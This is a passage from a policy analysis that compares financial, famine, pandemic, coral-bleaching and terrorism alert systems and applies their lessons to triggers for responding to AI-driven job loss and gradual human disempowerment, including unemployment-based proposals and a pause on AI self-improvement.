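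Beltran and colleagues found that credit gaps predicted crises well in advanced economies but much less well in emerging ones. They tested the gaps on 2007 and 2008, using settings chosen from data up to 2004. They left emerging economies out of this test because none in their sample had a crisis in those years. This excluded any false alarms there, so the test probably makes the method look more reliable than it was.

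The gap can also rise when nobody borrows more. If credit is 150 percent of GDP and GDP then falls by 5 percent, the ratio rises to about 158 percent, while the trend hardly moves. A gap of 2 points would become almost 10, and the formula would produce nearly the full buffer in the middle of a recession, when banks most need to keep lending. The Basel Committee recognised this problem from the start, and it is one reason regulators do not have to follow the formula.

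### When later data change the signal

A trend is hardest to estimate at the end of a series, because later data are not yet available. If credit has just risen sharply, the filter counts much of the increase as a departure from the trend. If credit then keeps rising for several years, rerunning the filter on the longer series assigns more of the original increase to the trend. The gap for the earlier date shrinks, even if statisticians have not revised the credit or GDP figures.

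According to Beltran and colleagues, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that several methods would have signalled excessive credit in the United States in late 2001 and again in the second quarter of 2003. Once later data were available, the same methods no longer showed an excess at either date. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that raising banks' capital requirements in response to the original signals would have reduced lending substantially.

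It is debatable whether those signals were false or early, since a banking crisis began in 2007, but both count as false under a three-year warning window. The revisions don't prove that the gap is useless, because Drehmann and Yetman's 30 percent error rate already reflects the uncertainty about the trend. They calculated each gap using only the years up to that date, though they used today's versions of the credit and GDP data, which makes the test slightly too easy. The revisions are a bigger problem for officials who have to defend a decision. A regulator who restricted lending in 2003 would have found a few years later that the official measure no longer supported the decision.

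### Simple models against complex ones

Machine learning can find patterns that a simple formula misses. Beutel and colleagues compared four machine learning methods with a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability. They scored each method by its usefulness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate when misses and false alarms matter equally. A perfect method scores 1, and one that always or never sounds the alarm scores 0. The alarms that Berg and Pattillo tested on the Asian crisis score about 0.1 on this scale.

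The table gives each method's scores using all ten indicators. The middle column shows scores on the data used to fit the models. The right-hand column shows scores for predictions from mid-2005 to 2016, each made using only earlier data.

| Method | Same data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.511 | 0.605 |
| Decision tree | 0.674 | 0.126 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 0.990 | −0.003 |
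| Nearest neighbours | 0.955 | −0.062 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | −0.186 |

The random forest classified past data almost perfectly but was no better than a constant alarm on new data, because it had fitted accidental features of the few crises it was trained on. Beutel and colleagues explain why a nearly perfect score should arouse suspicion. If half of all cases had an 80 percent chance of a crisis and the other half had a 20 percent chance, someone who knew these probabilities and raised the alarm only for the riskier half would still miss 20 percent of crises and sound a false alarm in 20 percent of quiet cases, for a usefulness of 0.6. A model that scores much higher than this on past data is fitting chance outcomes.

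The choice of indicators also mattered. Every method, including the logit, did worse than a constant alarm when it used only general economic data, such as GDP and inflation.

An earlier comparison favoured machine learning. Beutel and colleagues suspect this was because more than 95 percent of its pre-crisis periods fell in the years used for testing, so the first predictions depended on very few examples. But their own test covers essentially one event, the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Using data from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016, Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues at the Bank of England found that most machine-learning models beat logistic regression. Simple models may therefore lose their advantage when there are enough crises to learn from.

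### Holding a buffer without waiting for a signal

Regulators were supposed to have the countercyclical capital buffer ready before the next shock. The ECB's *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build up resilience* reports that at the end of 2019 it was only 0.3 percent of risk-weighted assets in the EU, compared with 4.0 percent for all capital buffers together. In much of Europe, the credit trend still included the boom before 2008, which kept the measured gap between credit and its trend low or negative for years. Even an accurate credit indicator could not have predicted the pandemic, so regulators who waited for a signal had little to release in 2020.

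Many regulators now require a buffer even when they judge risks to be neither low nor high, an approach known as "positive neutral". *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (Basel Committee, 2024) reports that a growing number of jurisdictions have chosen it. In January 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, and the European Central Bank published a joint report on the approach (ESRB, 2025). It explains that regulators adopt the approach partly because they are unsure when risks are building up. They also want to raise the buffer gradually, which costs less, and to have more capital to release after shocks of any kind. Most do not expect to require more capital at the peak of a boom than they would have otherwise. The report also suggests changing EU law to make the credit gap less prominent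 in setting the buffer.

By 31 March 2026, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area had adopted the approach, according to the ESRB's annual report for 2025. In all, 25 countries had a positive buffer in force or had announced one. Greece decided to raise its buffer to 0.5 percent although its authorities considered credit-cycle risks limited. Poland chose 2 percent and Spain 1 percent as their normal levels. The capital that euro area banks held for this buffer grew by 82.4 billion euros in the three years to the third quarter of 2025.

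Regulators still use indicators. Bulgaria announced an increase in its buffer to 2.25 percent in response to strong credit growth, and Croatia announced an increase to 2 percent because its risks were already high. Regulators now mostly use indicators to decide how far to raise the buffer above a basic level, so a missed signal does less damage than it would if the buffer started from zero.

### Applying this to a risk with no past crises

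People watching for structural disempowerment cannot borrow thresholds from finance, and they have no past cases in any country from which to estimate their own. Berg and Pattillo could set thresholds because their data included 70 currency crises. Any one country has a banking crisis only about every 20 to 25 years, and Drehmann and Yetman found that one way of estimating the credit trend worked much better when they pooled data from many countries. When Beutel and colleagues dropped the first ten years of their data, about a sixth of the observations, their logit model became less accurate.

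Drills could provide some cases of failure, but Rose and Spiegel's results suggest a limit to what monitors can learn from drills. A tax office might pass every drill and still fail because a supplier, or another ministry whose data it needs, can no longer work without AI. Monitors would therefore need to record which institutions share suppliers or depend on one another, as well as how capable each one is.

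With so few cases, Beutel and colleagues' results are another reason to choose a short list of indicators in advance and combine them simply. A more flexible model could fit the results of a few dozen drills almost perfectly and still mispredict the next one. The IMF's experience also suggests using the combined indicators to rank institutions by vulnerability rather than to predict the year in which one will fail. Timing could be somewhat easier to predict than in finance, because a currency crisis depends partly on when investors panic, while auditors retire at a fairly steady rate. But an institution can also lose its skilled staff in a single round of budget cuts.

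Berg and Pattillo warn that a successful warning system may stop working once people know about it and react to its signals, a problem Harvey also suspected with the yield curve. A ministry could also learn to satisfy an indicator, for instance by keeping enough qualified auditors on its payroll but giving them no cases to decide.

The practice of holding a buffer in normal times is easier to transfer because it does not depend on a forecast. For a tax office, the buffer would be a few auditors who keep working without AI. Choosing how many would be harder than setting a bank's buffer, which regulators can base on past loan losses. A bank can rebuild its capital from later profits, but a tax office may be unable to rebuild its staff, so it should replace these auditors as they leave, even in years when the AI works well.

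## How tiered alert systems for slow-moving global risks have fared

Many public warning systems use several levels, or tiers, each with its own threshold and ideally its own response, because some responses cost much more than others. Keeping a few auditors working without AI, for example, costs far less than rebuilding a whole audit office, so it makes sense to do it at a lower alarm level. Under the cost rule for triggers, an inspection that costs 1 and prevents harm worth 50 is worthwhile when the probability of that harm is above 2 percent, while a withdrawal of AI that costs 60 and prevents harm worth 100 needs a probability above 60 percent.

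Tiers can also give staff practice, because low-level alerts occur often enough for them to learn the routine and find its faults. A number or colour gives the public a short way to talk about danger.

The five systems below differ in who sets the level and what follows from it. The American colour code for terrorism had the clearest link between levels and responses but still lost the public's confidence, which makes it a useful contrast even though terrorism is not a slow-moving risk.

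| System | Who sets the level | On what data | What follows automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine scale (IPC) | Analysts from governments, UN agencies and charities | Surveys of hunger, malnutrition and deaths | Nothing |
| Pandemic alerts | Head of the World Health Organization, after expert advice | Countries' reports of cases | Non-binding advice to governments; in 2009, some vaccine contracts |
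| Coral bleaching alerts | A US government agency, by formula | Satellite readings of sea temperature | Nothing |
| US terrorism colour code, 2002–2011 | Homeland security officials | Intelligence | Protective measures at federal agencies |
| Doomsday Clock | A board of experts | The board's judgement | Nothing |

### A famine level that requires deaths

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) has five phases, from adequate food to famine. USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022), from the US aid agency that has since closed, gives criteria for the upper four. At least 20 percent of households must be experiencing the conditions of that phase or worse, and the area must also meet these criteria:

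| Phase | Acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Stressed | 5–10% | Under 1 |
| 3, Crisis | 10–15% | Under 1 |
| 4, Emergency | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5, Famine | 30% or more, among young children | 2 or more |

An area is in famine only when hunger, malnutrition and deaths have all reached their thresholds, so households can be in Phase 5 when their area is not (IPC 2025). If some of the data is missing but the rest points to famine, analysts can use the label "Famine Likely", according to the American-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET 2024). A writer for African Arguments asked whether a place where 28 percent of children are malnourished is really not in famine. Any cut-off invites that objection, but the death criterion is a more serious problem because many people die before it is met. If a region of a million people spends three months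 in Phase 4, between 9,000 and 18,000 of them die, including some who would have died anyway, before the region qualifies as being in famine.

Somalia reached that level on 20 July 2011, when the UN declared famine in two southern regions. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, count 11 months of escalating warnings before then. According to ENN, a network of nutrition specialists, forecasters correctly predicted poor rains for late 2010, and in December a regional working group called for "preemptive action". On 15 March 2011 FEWS NET described the situation as already alarming. About 258,000 people died in the famine, and later estimates suggest roughly half of them died before the declaration.

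Aid agencies and donors did not scale up their response until the declaration. Funding for southern and central Somalia had halved between 2008 and 2011, as the United States tried to keep aid away from al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled much of the area. Seal and Bailey report that agencies did not even increase their joint appeal, because they thought donors would refuse. GSDRC, summarising a study by the think tank Chatham House, explains more generally that governments act early only if they expect to be politically rewarded for acting or punished for not acting.

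Better thresholds alone would not have solved this. Seal and Bailey argue that agencies must also be present, have access, staff and supplies, and be safe from prosecution. The World Food Programme had left the area in January 2010, al-Shabaab then banned it, and aid workers feared charges under American anti-terrorism law. But Médecins Sans Frontières, the Red Cross and several Islamic charities could still work there, so earlier funding would probably have saved some lives.

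Forecasting that an area will reach the top alert level can help avert it. In 2022 analysts projected famine in parts of Somalia, donors sent far more aid, and the areas never met the criteria. Researchers later estimated that the drought still caused about 43,000 extra deaths that year, so the response was not a complete success even though famine did not occur.

### Pandemic phases that measured only spread

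On 11 June 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) moved to Phase 6 of its six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, after a new H1N1 virus had spread through communities in several parts of the world. Some governments had contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect at Phase 6. When the virus turned out to be mild for most people, critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to enrich those companies.

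An independent committee examined the response in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). It found no evidence of commercial influence and concluded that WHO had delayed Phase 6 until the spread was undeniable. But it criticised the scale for measuring how widely a virus had spread and not how ill it made people. The scale also had more phases than distinct responses, so a health ministry did not always have to do anything new when the phase changed. The committee's chair, Harvey Fineberg, later argued in CIDRAP's *Fineberg* that responses should depend on both spread and severity.

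Measuring severity early would have been difficult. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. In August, scientific advisers to the US president described a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate of deaths. A severity scale based on those figures would also have produced a high alert. The committee recommended measuring severity in every influenza season, so that health officials could practise on ordinary epidemics. It also recommended simpler phases, such as baseline, alert and pandemic.

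WHO can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern", a separate legal alert that for years was either on or off. In January 2020 its emergency committee split over whether the new coronavirus qualified, and some members wanted an intermediate level. WHO declared the emergency a week later, on 30 January. Many governments took strong measures only after WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although that word had no legal force.

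Governments have since amended the health regulations to add a level. Since 19 September 2025, WHO has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", its highest alert. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists conditions that include a threat of international spread and a threat to the capacity of health systems. The conditions therefore take account of severity, at least indirectly, and WHO can act on a risk before the damage occurs. But the new level sits above the old alarm, whereas the committee members in January 2020 had wanted one below it. An outbreak that is worrying but not yet an international emergency still has no formal level. Poorer countries also wanted a new fund to help them carry out the regulations, but the United States and other wealthy countries resisted, according to Think Global Health (2024). The United States later rejected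 the amendments.

### A coral scale that ran out of levels

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues alerts for coral bleaching from satellite data. Its main measure is the degree heating week, which combines how hot the water is with how long the heat lasts. Water that stays 2°C above the usual summer maximum for six weeks adds 12 degree heating weeks. (The formula ignores excesses below 1°C and anything more than 12 weeks old.)

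Until December 2023 the highest level, Alert Level 2, covered everything from 8 degree heating weeks upwards. That year, heat over large parts of the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific went so far beyond 8 that the map no longer distinguished reefs likely to lose their most sensitive corals from reefs likely to lose nearly all of them. NOAA (2024) describes how it added three levels. The present scale, from slides by NOAA, is:

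| Alert level | Degree heating weeks | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–8 | Bleaching across the reef |
| 2 | 8–12 | Death of heat-sensitive corals |
| 3 | 12–16 | Death of corals of several species |
| 4 | 16–20 | Death of more than half of corals |
| 5 | Over 20 | Death of more than 80% of corals |

NOAA handled this change well. It left the lower thresholds unchanged, and it could redraw the 2023 map with the new levels because it had kept the underlying measurements. Groups that monitor AI and divide a new index into levels should likewise publish the index itself, since they may not know how far it will go.

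The alerts have been quick and fairly objective, but they do not oblige anyone to respond. Local groups sometimes do, as in Florida in 2023, when conservationists moved corals from nurseries in the sea to tanks on land, but nobody can do that for a whole ocean. According to NOAA Coral Reef Watch's *Current Global Bleaching* (2026), heat capable of causing bleaching reached 84.4 percent of the world's reef area from 2023 to 2025, up from 68.2 percent in the previous global event. *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026), from the international monitoring network GCRMN, reports that living coral cover fell by 8.9 percent between 2023 and 2024, the largest one-year fall on record.

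In December 2026 forecasters expected a record El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, to bring more marine heatwaves. In *Super El Niño could bleach Pacific coral reefs*, Ilanko (2026) asked experts whether reefs could be protected. The Samoan scientist Aleluia Taise-Uili answered "Not protected" and recommended restoring reefs with heat-resistant corals. Reef managers can use the alerts to limit and repair damage, but no alert level triggers the worldwide cut in emissions that would lower the temperature.

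### Levels that rarely come down

After the September 2001 attacks, the United States introduced a terrorism alert scale with five colours, from green (low) to red (severe). According to Security Magazine (2010), officials had changed the level 16 times by December 2010 but never set it below yellow, the middle level. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain. On 2 November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still showed yellow for the country and orange for all flights.

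An official who lowers the terrorism alert level just before an attack will be blamed, while one who leaves it raised faces no obvious penalty. But raised alerts burdened the people who had to respond, at least at first. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, found that federal agencies and states generally received no specific information about the threat when the level went up to orange. Most federal agencies told GAO that they operated at heightened security whatever the colour, so they had little to add. Later alerts were more specific, such as one in 2004 for financial firms in three places. But in 2009 a government task force described the public's attitude as indifference at best.

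The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that the task force wanted officials to lower a raised level within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with specific alerts that expire on a set date (Security Magazine, *Say Goodbye to Color-coded Terror Alerts*, 2011). An expiry date helps only if officials let alerts lapse, and the department spent years renewing the general terrorism bulletins it began issuing in 2015.

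Coral bleaching is a harder case because the danger may not go away. NOAA announced only in June 2026 that the latest global event had probably ended in mid-2025. NOAA's *World's Fourth Mass Coral Bleaching Event Likely Ended in 2025* (2026) explains that it is becoming difficult to define when an event begins or ends because reefs now bleach almost every year. Lowering the alert level to keep people's attention would be misleading, but reporting the change since last year alongside the level would at least give them something new to notice.

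The Doomsday Clock has also moved mostly in one direction, toward midnight. The magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used the Clock since 1947 to express how close humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight representing catastrophe. It stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War and last moved away from midnight in 2010. On 27 January 2026 the magazine's Science and Security Board set it to 85 seconds, the closest ever. The *Bulletin*'s *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) cites nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI, among other dangers.

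The board publishes its reasons but no rule for turning them into seconds, so the move from 17 minutes to 85 seconds does not mean that catastrophe has become 12 times as likely. Changes are also hard to interpret because the Clock combines all the dangers, and progress on arms control could cancel out a new biological threat. The psychologist Steven Pinker has dismissed the Clock as a stunt to frighten people. Critics also point out that it stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war. Its defenders reply that the crisis ended before the magazine could react, and that the Clock is meant to follow longer trends.

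The Doomsday Clock attracts attention every January, which few indicators do. But no government has agreed to do anything at a given setting, and the Clock's board complains that the major powers became more aggressive after its warning in 2025. An index of human influence that experts set by judgement, with no published rule and no agreed response, would probably also get headlines but little action from governments.

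### Pressure on the people who set the level

Governments have reasons to avoid a high alert level on their own territory. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) notes that many fear the word "famine" could drive away investment. Ethiopia expelled the IPC in 2021 after a warning of human-caused famine and accused UN officials of meddling, according to Michigan Public (2025).

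Donors can apply pressure too. In December 2024 FEWS NET withdrew a warning of famine in northern Gaza after the US ambassador to Israel publicly criticised its population figures. In early 2025 the Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid suspended the whole network for about half a year. FEWS NET normally forecasts hunger six to nine months ahead, so planners also had no forecasts for the months after it reopened.

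In summer 2026 FEWS NET stopped updating its reports on Somalia, although about 6.5 million people there faced acute food insecurity. It also left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular briefing on expected food aid needs. The US administration had cut aid to all three. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior US aid official, told NPR that the government did not want its own system to document the damage. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities, and on 31 August it promised to resume reporting on the three countries in September. Outsiders cannot be sure of the department's motive, but a monitor funded by one government can lose data in the places where that government's decisions do harm.

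The UN's own food data remained available, so a second source of funding offers some protection. A fixed formula also helps, because an official who dislikes a coral alert cannot easily dispute a satellite reading. The colour-coded US terrorism alerts depended on judgement. Tom Ridge, the first US homeland security secretary, later wrote that cabinet colleagues had pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 presidential election. Former colleagues denied any political motive, and the level did not change, but the story reinforced many people's suspicion that politics influenced the alerts.

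Keeping an alert committee's membership secret can create suspicion even when nobody has pressured its members. During the 2009 pandemic, WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members confidential to shield them from outside influence, but the review found that this made people think WHO had something to hide. The review recommended publishing future members' names and interests when WHO proposes to appoint them.

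### Paying for a response before the alarm

After the 2011 famine in Somalia, Seal and Bailey suggested funds that release money when agreed warning triggers are met, so that agencies would not have to wait for a political decision. Aid organisations call this *anticipatory finance*. Donors commit the money and agencies agree how to spend it before a forecast or indicator triggers its release.

Some of the best evidence comes from Bangladesh. In July 2020 a forecast of severe flooding triggered the release of money from the UN's emergency fund, and the World Food Programme sent about 53 dollars each to more than 23,000 households before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared recipients with similar households that received nothing. Recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood and were still eating better three months later. The trigger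 clearly made the payment fast, but the study is weaker evidence of how much the speed mattered, because it mainly compares cash with no cash, and money that arrived a month later would also have helped.

Estimates of the savings from acting early are generally favourable. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization calculated that every dollar it spent early produced benefits worth about 3.50 dollars in a Kenyan drought and 7.10 dollars in a harsh Mongolian winter, largely by keeping livestock alive. The agency was assessing its own projects, and its figures depend on assumptions about how many animals would otherwise have died. Both figures also come from cases in which the danger arrived. A fair estimate would include false alarms, although cash given to poor families still helps them when no disaster follows.

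A badly designed trigger can also delay a payout. Malawi paid about 4.7 million dollars for drought insurance for the 2015–2016 season. The rains failed, and the government declared a disaster in April 2016. Some 6.7 million people needed food aid, but the insurer's model, which used rainfall to estimate damage, put the number affected at only about 21,000, too few for a payout. The model was based on a slower-maturing type of maize than most farmers grew. After a review the insurer agreed to pay about 8 million dollars, but the money arrived in early 2017, long after the harvest had failed.

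Governments also tend to create such funds only after a disaster. The review of the 2009 pandemic recommended an emergency fund of at least 100 million dollars for WHO. Member states agreed to set one up in 2015, after Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa.

The equivalent for a tax office that relies on AI would be a reserve for hiring and training auditors, available without a new budget vote if the office fails a drill. Malawi's experience is a reason to let an independent panel release the money even if the office passes, in case the drill tests the wrong thing.

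## Linking AI indicators to policy responses

Most published proposals for tying a policy response to a measured effect of AI are about jobs. They would start or enlarge payments, taxes or public hiring as people lose work, usually with the unemployment rate as the trigger. Even these proposals are uncommon. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work introduced in the US Congress in the year to March 2026, which mainly aimed to improve data and training.

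### Proposals tied to job losses

Anthropic's economic policy framework of June 2026 sorts responses for the United States into three tiers, according to how badly AI disrupts work.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with workers struggling to keep up with changing jobs | Investment accounts for everyone, top-up pay for people who move to worse-paid work, training grants |
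| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules that slow displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possible new taxes on AI or capital, more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

A government could not yet write these thresholds into law as triggers. The framework does not specify how long unemployment must stay at a given level, who decides that it has, or what should happen at 7 percent. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8 percent of April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent of 1933. For the third tier, Anthropic lists candidate policies but says it is not ready to advocate any of them.

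The second tier matters most for gradual disempowerment because it includes limits on how fast firms replace people. Anthropic would support such limits only if they applied to every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to competitors. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 percent would put another 8.5 million people out of work before the limits begin. Anthropic sells the technology that the limits would slow, so there is good reason for someone else to set the unemployment threshold.

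A bill in the House of Representatives has a more exact trigger. Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August. It would tax large AI companies at rates that rise once unemployment passes 5.0 percent, and spend the money on creating jobs in areas such as housing and child care. The bill uses a measure of unemployment called U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there are no jobs. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, before any increase a company would owe either 2 percent of the value of the tokens it processes (the small units of text that AI models work with) or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is more. A company with tokens worth 10 billion dollars and AI revenue of 8 billion would therefore pay 240 million dollars.

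The bill's response is small compared with the problem it is meant to solve. At the starting tax rate of 3 percent, 100 billion dollars of annual AI revenue would raise 3 billion dollars, enough for 50,000 jobs at 60,000 dollars each. One percentage point of unemployment is 1.7 million people, and hiring all of them at that cost would take 102 billion dollars a year. Higher tax rates and growing AI sales would narrow the gap. The bill went to two committees and has not reached a vote. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

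Other politicians have proposed different triggers. In February 2026 Senator Brian Schatz was planning a bill that would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). In April Alex Bores, then a candidate for Congress in New York, proposed an "AI dividend" that would pay Americans directly if AI displaced many workers. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes Bores comparing it to fire insurance.

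In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores names three triggers for the dividend: a sustained fall in labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), squeezed wages in affected sectors, or fast AI-driven productivity growth without matching growth in jobs. The triggers are meant to keep politicians from deciding case by case, but none has a numerical threshold, so somebody would still have to decide when one has been met. American participation fell from about 67 percent in 2000 to under 63 percent in 2015, partly because the population aged, so a loosely written rule would have started the payments long before ChatGPT existed. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of the effect of ageing.

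### How automatic triggers have worked in recessions

The United States has had an automatic trigger for longer unemployment benefits since 1970. Regular benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states, and the Extended Benefits programme normally adds 13 more. A state must start the programme when its insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers drawing regular benefits, averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 20 percent higher than its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. States can add other triggers, such as a total unemployment rate of at least 6.5 percent that is also at least 10 percent above its level a year or two earlier.

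Anthropic notes that these triggers "can fire late and unevenly", and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. They fire unevenly partly because states choose different options. The insured rate also leaves out graduates who have never had a job and people whose benefits have run out, so it can fall during a long slump even if nobody finds work.

Comparing the rate with earlier years also causes a problem common to any moving baseline, which is that a lasting rise becomes part of the baseline. Suppose a state's insured rate rises from 3 to 5.5 percent and stays there. At first it is 83 percent above its earlier level, and the extra weeks begin. Two years later it is no higher than in the comparison years, so they stop. After the 2008 financial crisis Congress temporarily let states compare with three years earlier, but many still lost the programme, including California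 in May 2012, when its unemployment rate was above 10 percent. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, a trigger like this would switch off just as people were running out of savings. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states, which would fix the unevenness but not necessarily the moving baseline.

The Sahm rule is a simpler trigger, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 for starting automatic payments to households, although Congress never adopted it for that purpose. It gives a signal when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. In data from 1970 to 2020, it identified every American recession without a false alarm, usually a few months after the recession had begun, which is too late for a forecast but early enough to send people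 money.

The Sahm rule signaled a recession in July 2024, but none followed. Unemployment had averaged 4.13 percent over three months, 0.53 points above the previous year's low of 3.60 percent. Sahm doubted the signal at the time because much of the rise came from more people looking for work, including immigrants, rather than from layoffs. Under the 2019 proposal, the payments would have gone out anyway, totaling about 0.7 percent of GDP, or roughly 200 billion dollars in 2024, while the central bank was still trying to bring inflation down.

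### Whether unemployment is the right trigger

Anthropic chose unemployment because statisticians measure it regularly, people understand it, and it directly reflects the health of the labour market. Each month's American figure usually comes out within about a week of the month's end, and statisticians rarely revise it much.

How well it works depends on how the jobs disappear. The table below applies three of the triggers above to three invented paths, all starting at 4 percent unemployment.

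| Path | Sahm rule | Above 5.5% for two quarters | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises to 6% in six months and stays there | Month 3 | Month 9 | Never |
| Unemployment rises by 0.04 points a month | Never | After 3.5 years | After 12.5 years |
| People lose jobs but stop looking for work | Never | Never | Never |

In the second path, the three-month average unemployment rate is never more than 0.48 points above its low of the past year, so the Sahm rule does not trigger, even though unemployment would reach almost 9 percent in ten years. A fixed threshold for the unemployment rate would eventually be reached. A government that expects AI to displace people gradually therefore needs such a threshold, perhaps alongside a rule like Sahm's for sudden shocks.

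Both kinds of rule miss the third path because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. Take a labour force of 100 people, 96 with jobs and four without. If five more lose their jobs and keep looking, unemployment rises from 4 to 9 percent. If those five stop looking, it rises only to 4.2 percent (four out of 95). The House bill's U-4 measure would count some of them, but only those who looked for work in the past year and stopped because they thought there was none. It would still leave out people who retire early.

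Unemployment can stay low while firms hire fewer entry-level workers, as Massenkoff and McCrory's US data suggest. Anthropic recommends watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income as well, but does not set thresholds or policy responses for them.

Another weakness is that the unemployment rate does not show why people are out of work. It reached 10 percent in October 2009 and passed 14 percent in April 2020. AI caused neither rise, so slowing its adoption would not have helped the people who were laid off.

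Several states have tried to measure AI's role in job losses by asking employers. New York added a question about automation to the notices that firms file before mass layoffs. No employer had named AI by October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025), although a recruiting firm had counted about 17,000 job losses that year for which AI or automation was a stated cause. Firms may avoid blaming AI for fear of a public backlash, or may exaggerate its role to impress shareholders.

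Employers' reports of whether AI caused a layoff would be even less reliable if money depended on them. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes a New Jersey bill that would give people displaced by AI 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits. Their employers would have to give 90 days' notice and could face penalties of up to $3,000 per worker. An employer could avoid the notice requirement and the penalties by calling the layoffs a restructuring, and the workers would then lose the extra benefits.

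### The case for a simple trigger

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends repairing ordinary unemployment insurance rather than creating AI-specific schemes, because nobody knows whom AI will displace. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A government that had created a subsidy for radiologists would have wasted its money. Unemployment insurance pays whoever loses a job, and it already exists in every US state.

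Readers of the essay raised two good objections. American unemployment benefits usually last about half a year and require people to keep applying for jobs, which makes little sense if AI has taken the jobs. They also exclude people who have never had a job. One reader points out that removing these conditions would turn the benefits into a universal basic income.

The argument for simple triggers is convincing for income support. A laid-off clerk needs to pay the rent whether the cause was AI or a recession, so the trigger does not have to distinguish them. The argument is much weaker for measures that restrict AI, because they help only if AI is the cause. It would be sensible to pay benefits based on unemployment alone, but to require separate evidence of AI's role before slowing its adoption. That evidence could come from comparing similar firms that do and do not use AI.

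Some measures should start before any trigger is met. Anthropic puts investment accounts in its first tier because they have to start "before disruption is visible". At 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,650 in 20 years but only about $1,280 in five. The computer systems that pay unemployment benefits also need replacing beforehand, because even a perfect trigger is of little use to people whose payments arrive months late. Many states still use old systems that broke down under the volume of claims in the pandemic.

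Governments also cannot simply add each tier of measures to the previous one. Anthropic warns that some early measures could do harm if demand for human work fell permanently, because they strengthen the link between having a job and having an income. A tax credit for firms that keep their staff might be sensible in a short slump but wasteful after ten years. Each such measure therefore needs a rule for when to end it as well as when to start it.

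### Triggers on the technology itself

Limits on AI development could take effect before anyone loses a job. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines a law that would include a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The trigger would be a company training a much stronger model, and the response would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before the company could use that model to help build the next one.

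According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and the wait could grow over time. No law requires one, and the company itself judges which of its models are strong enough for the wait to apply.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay could be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Even 18 months is only a quarter of the six years that the tax office in the earlier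 example needed to detect a decline, change the law and train new auditors.

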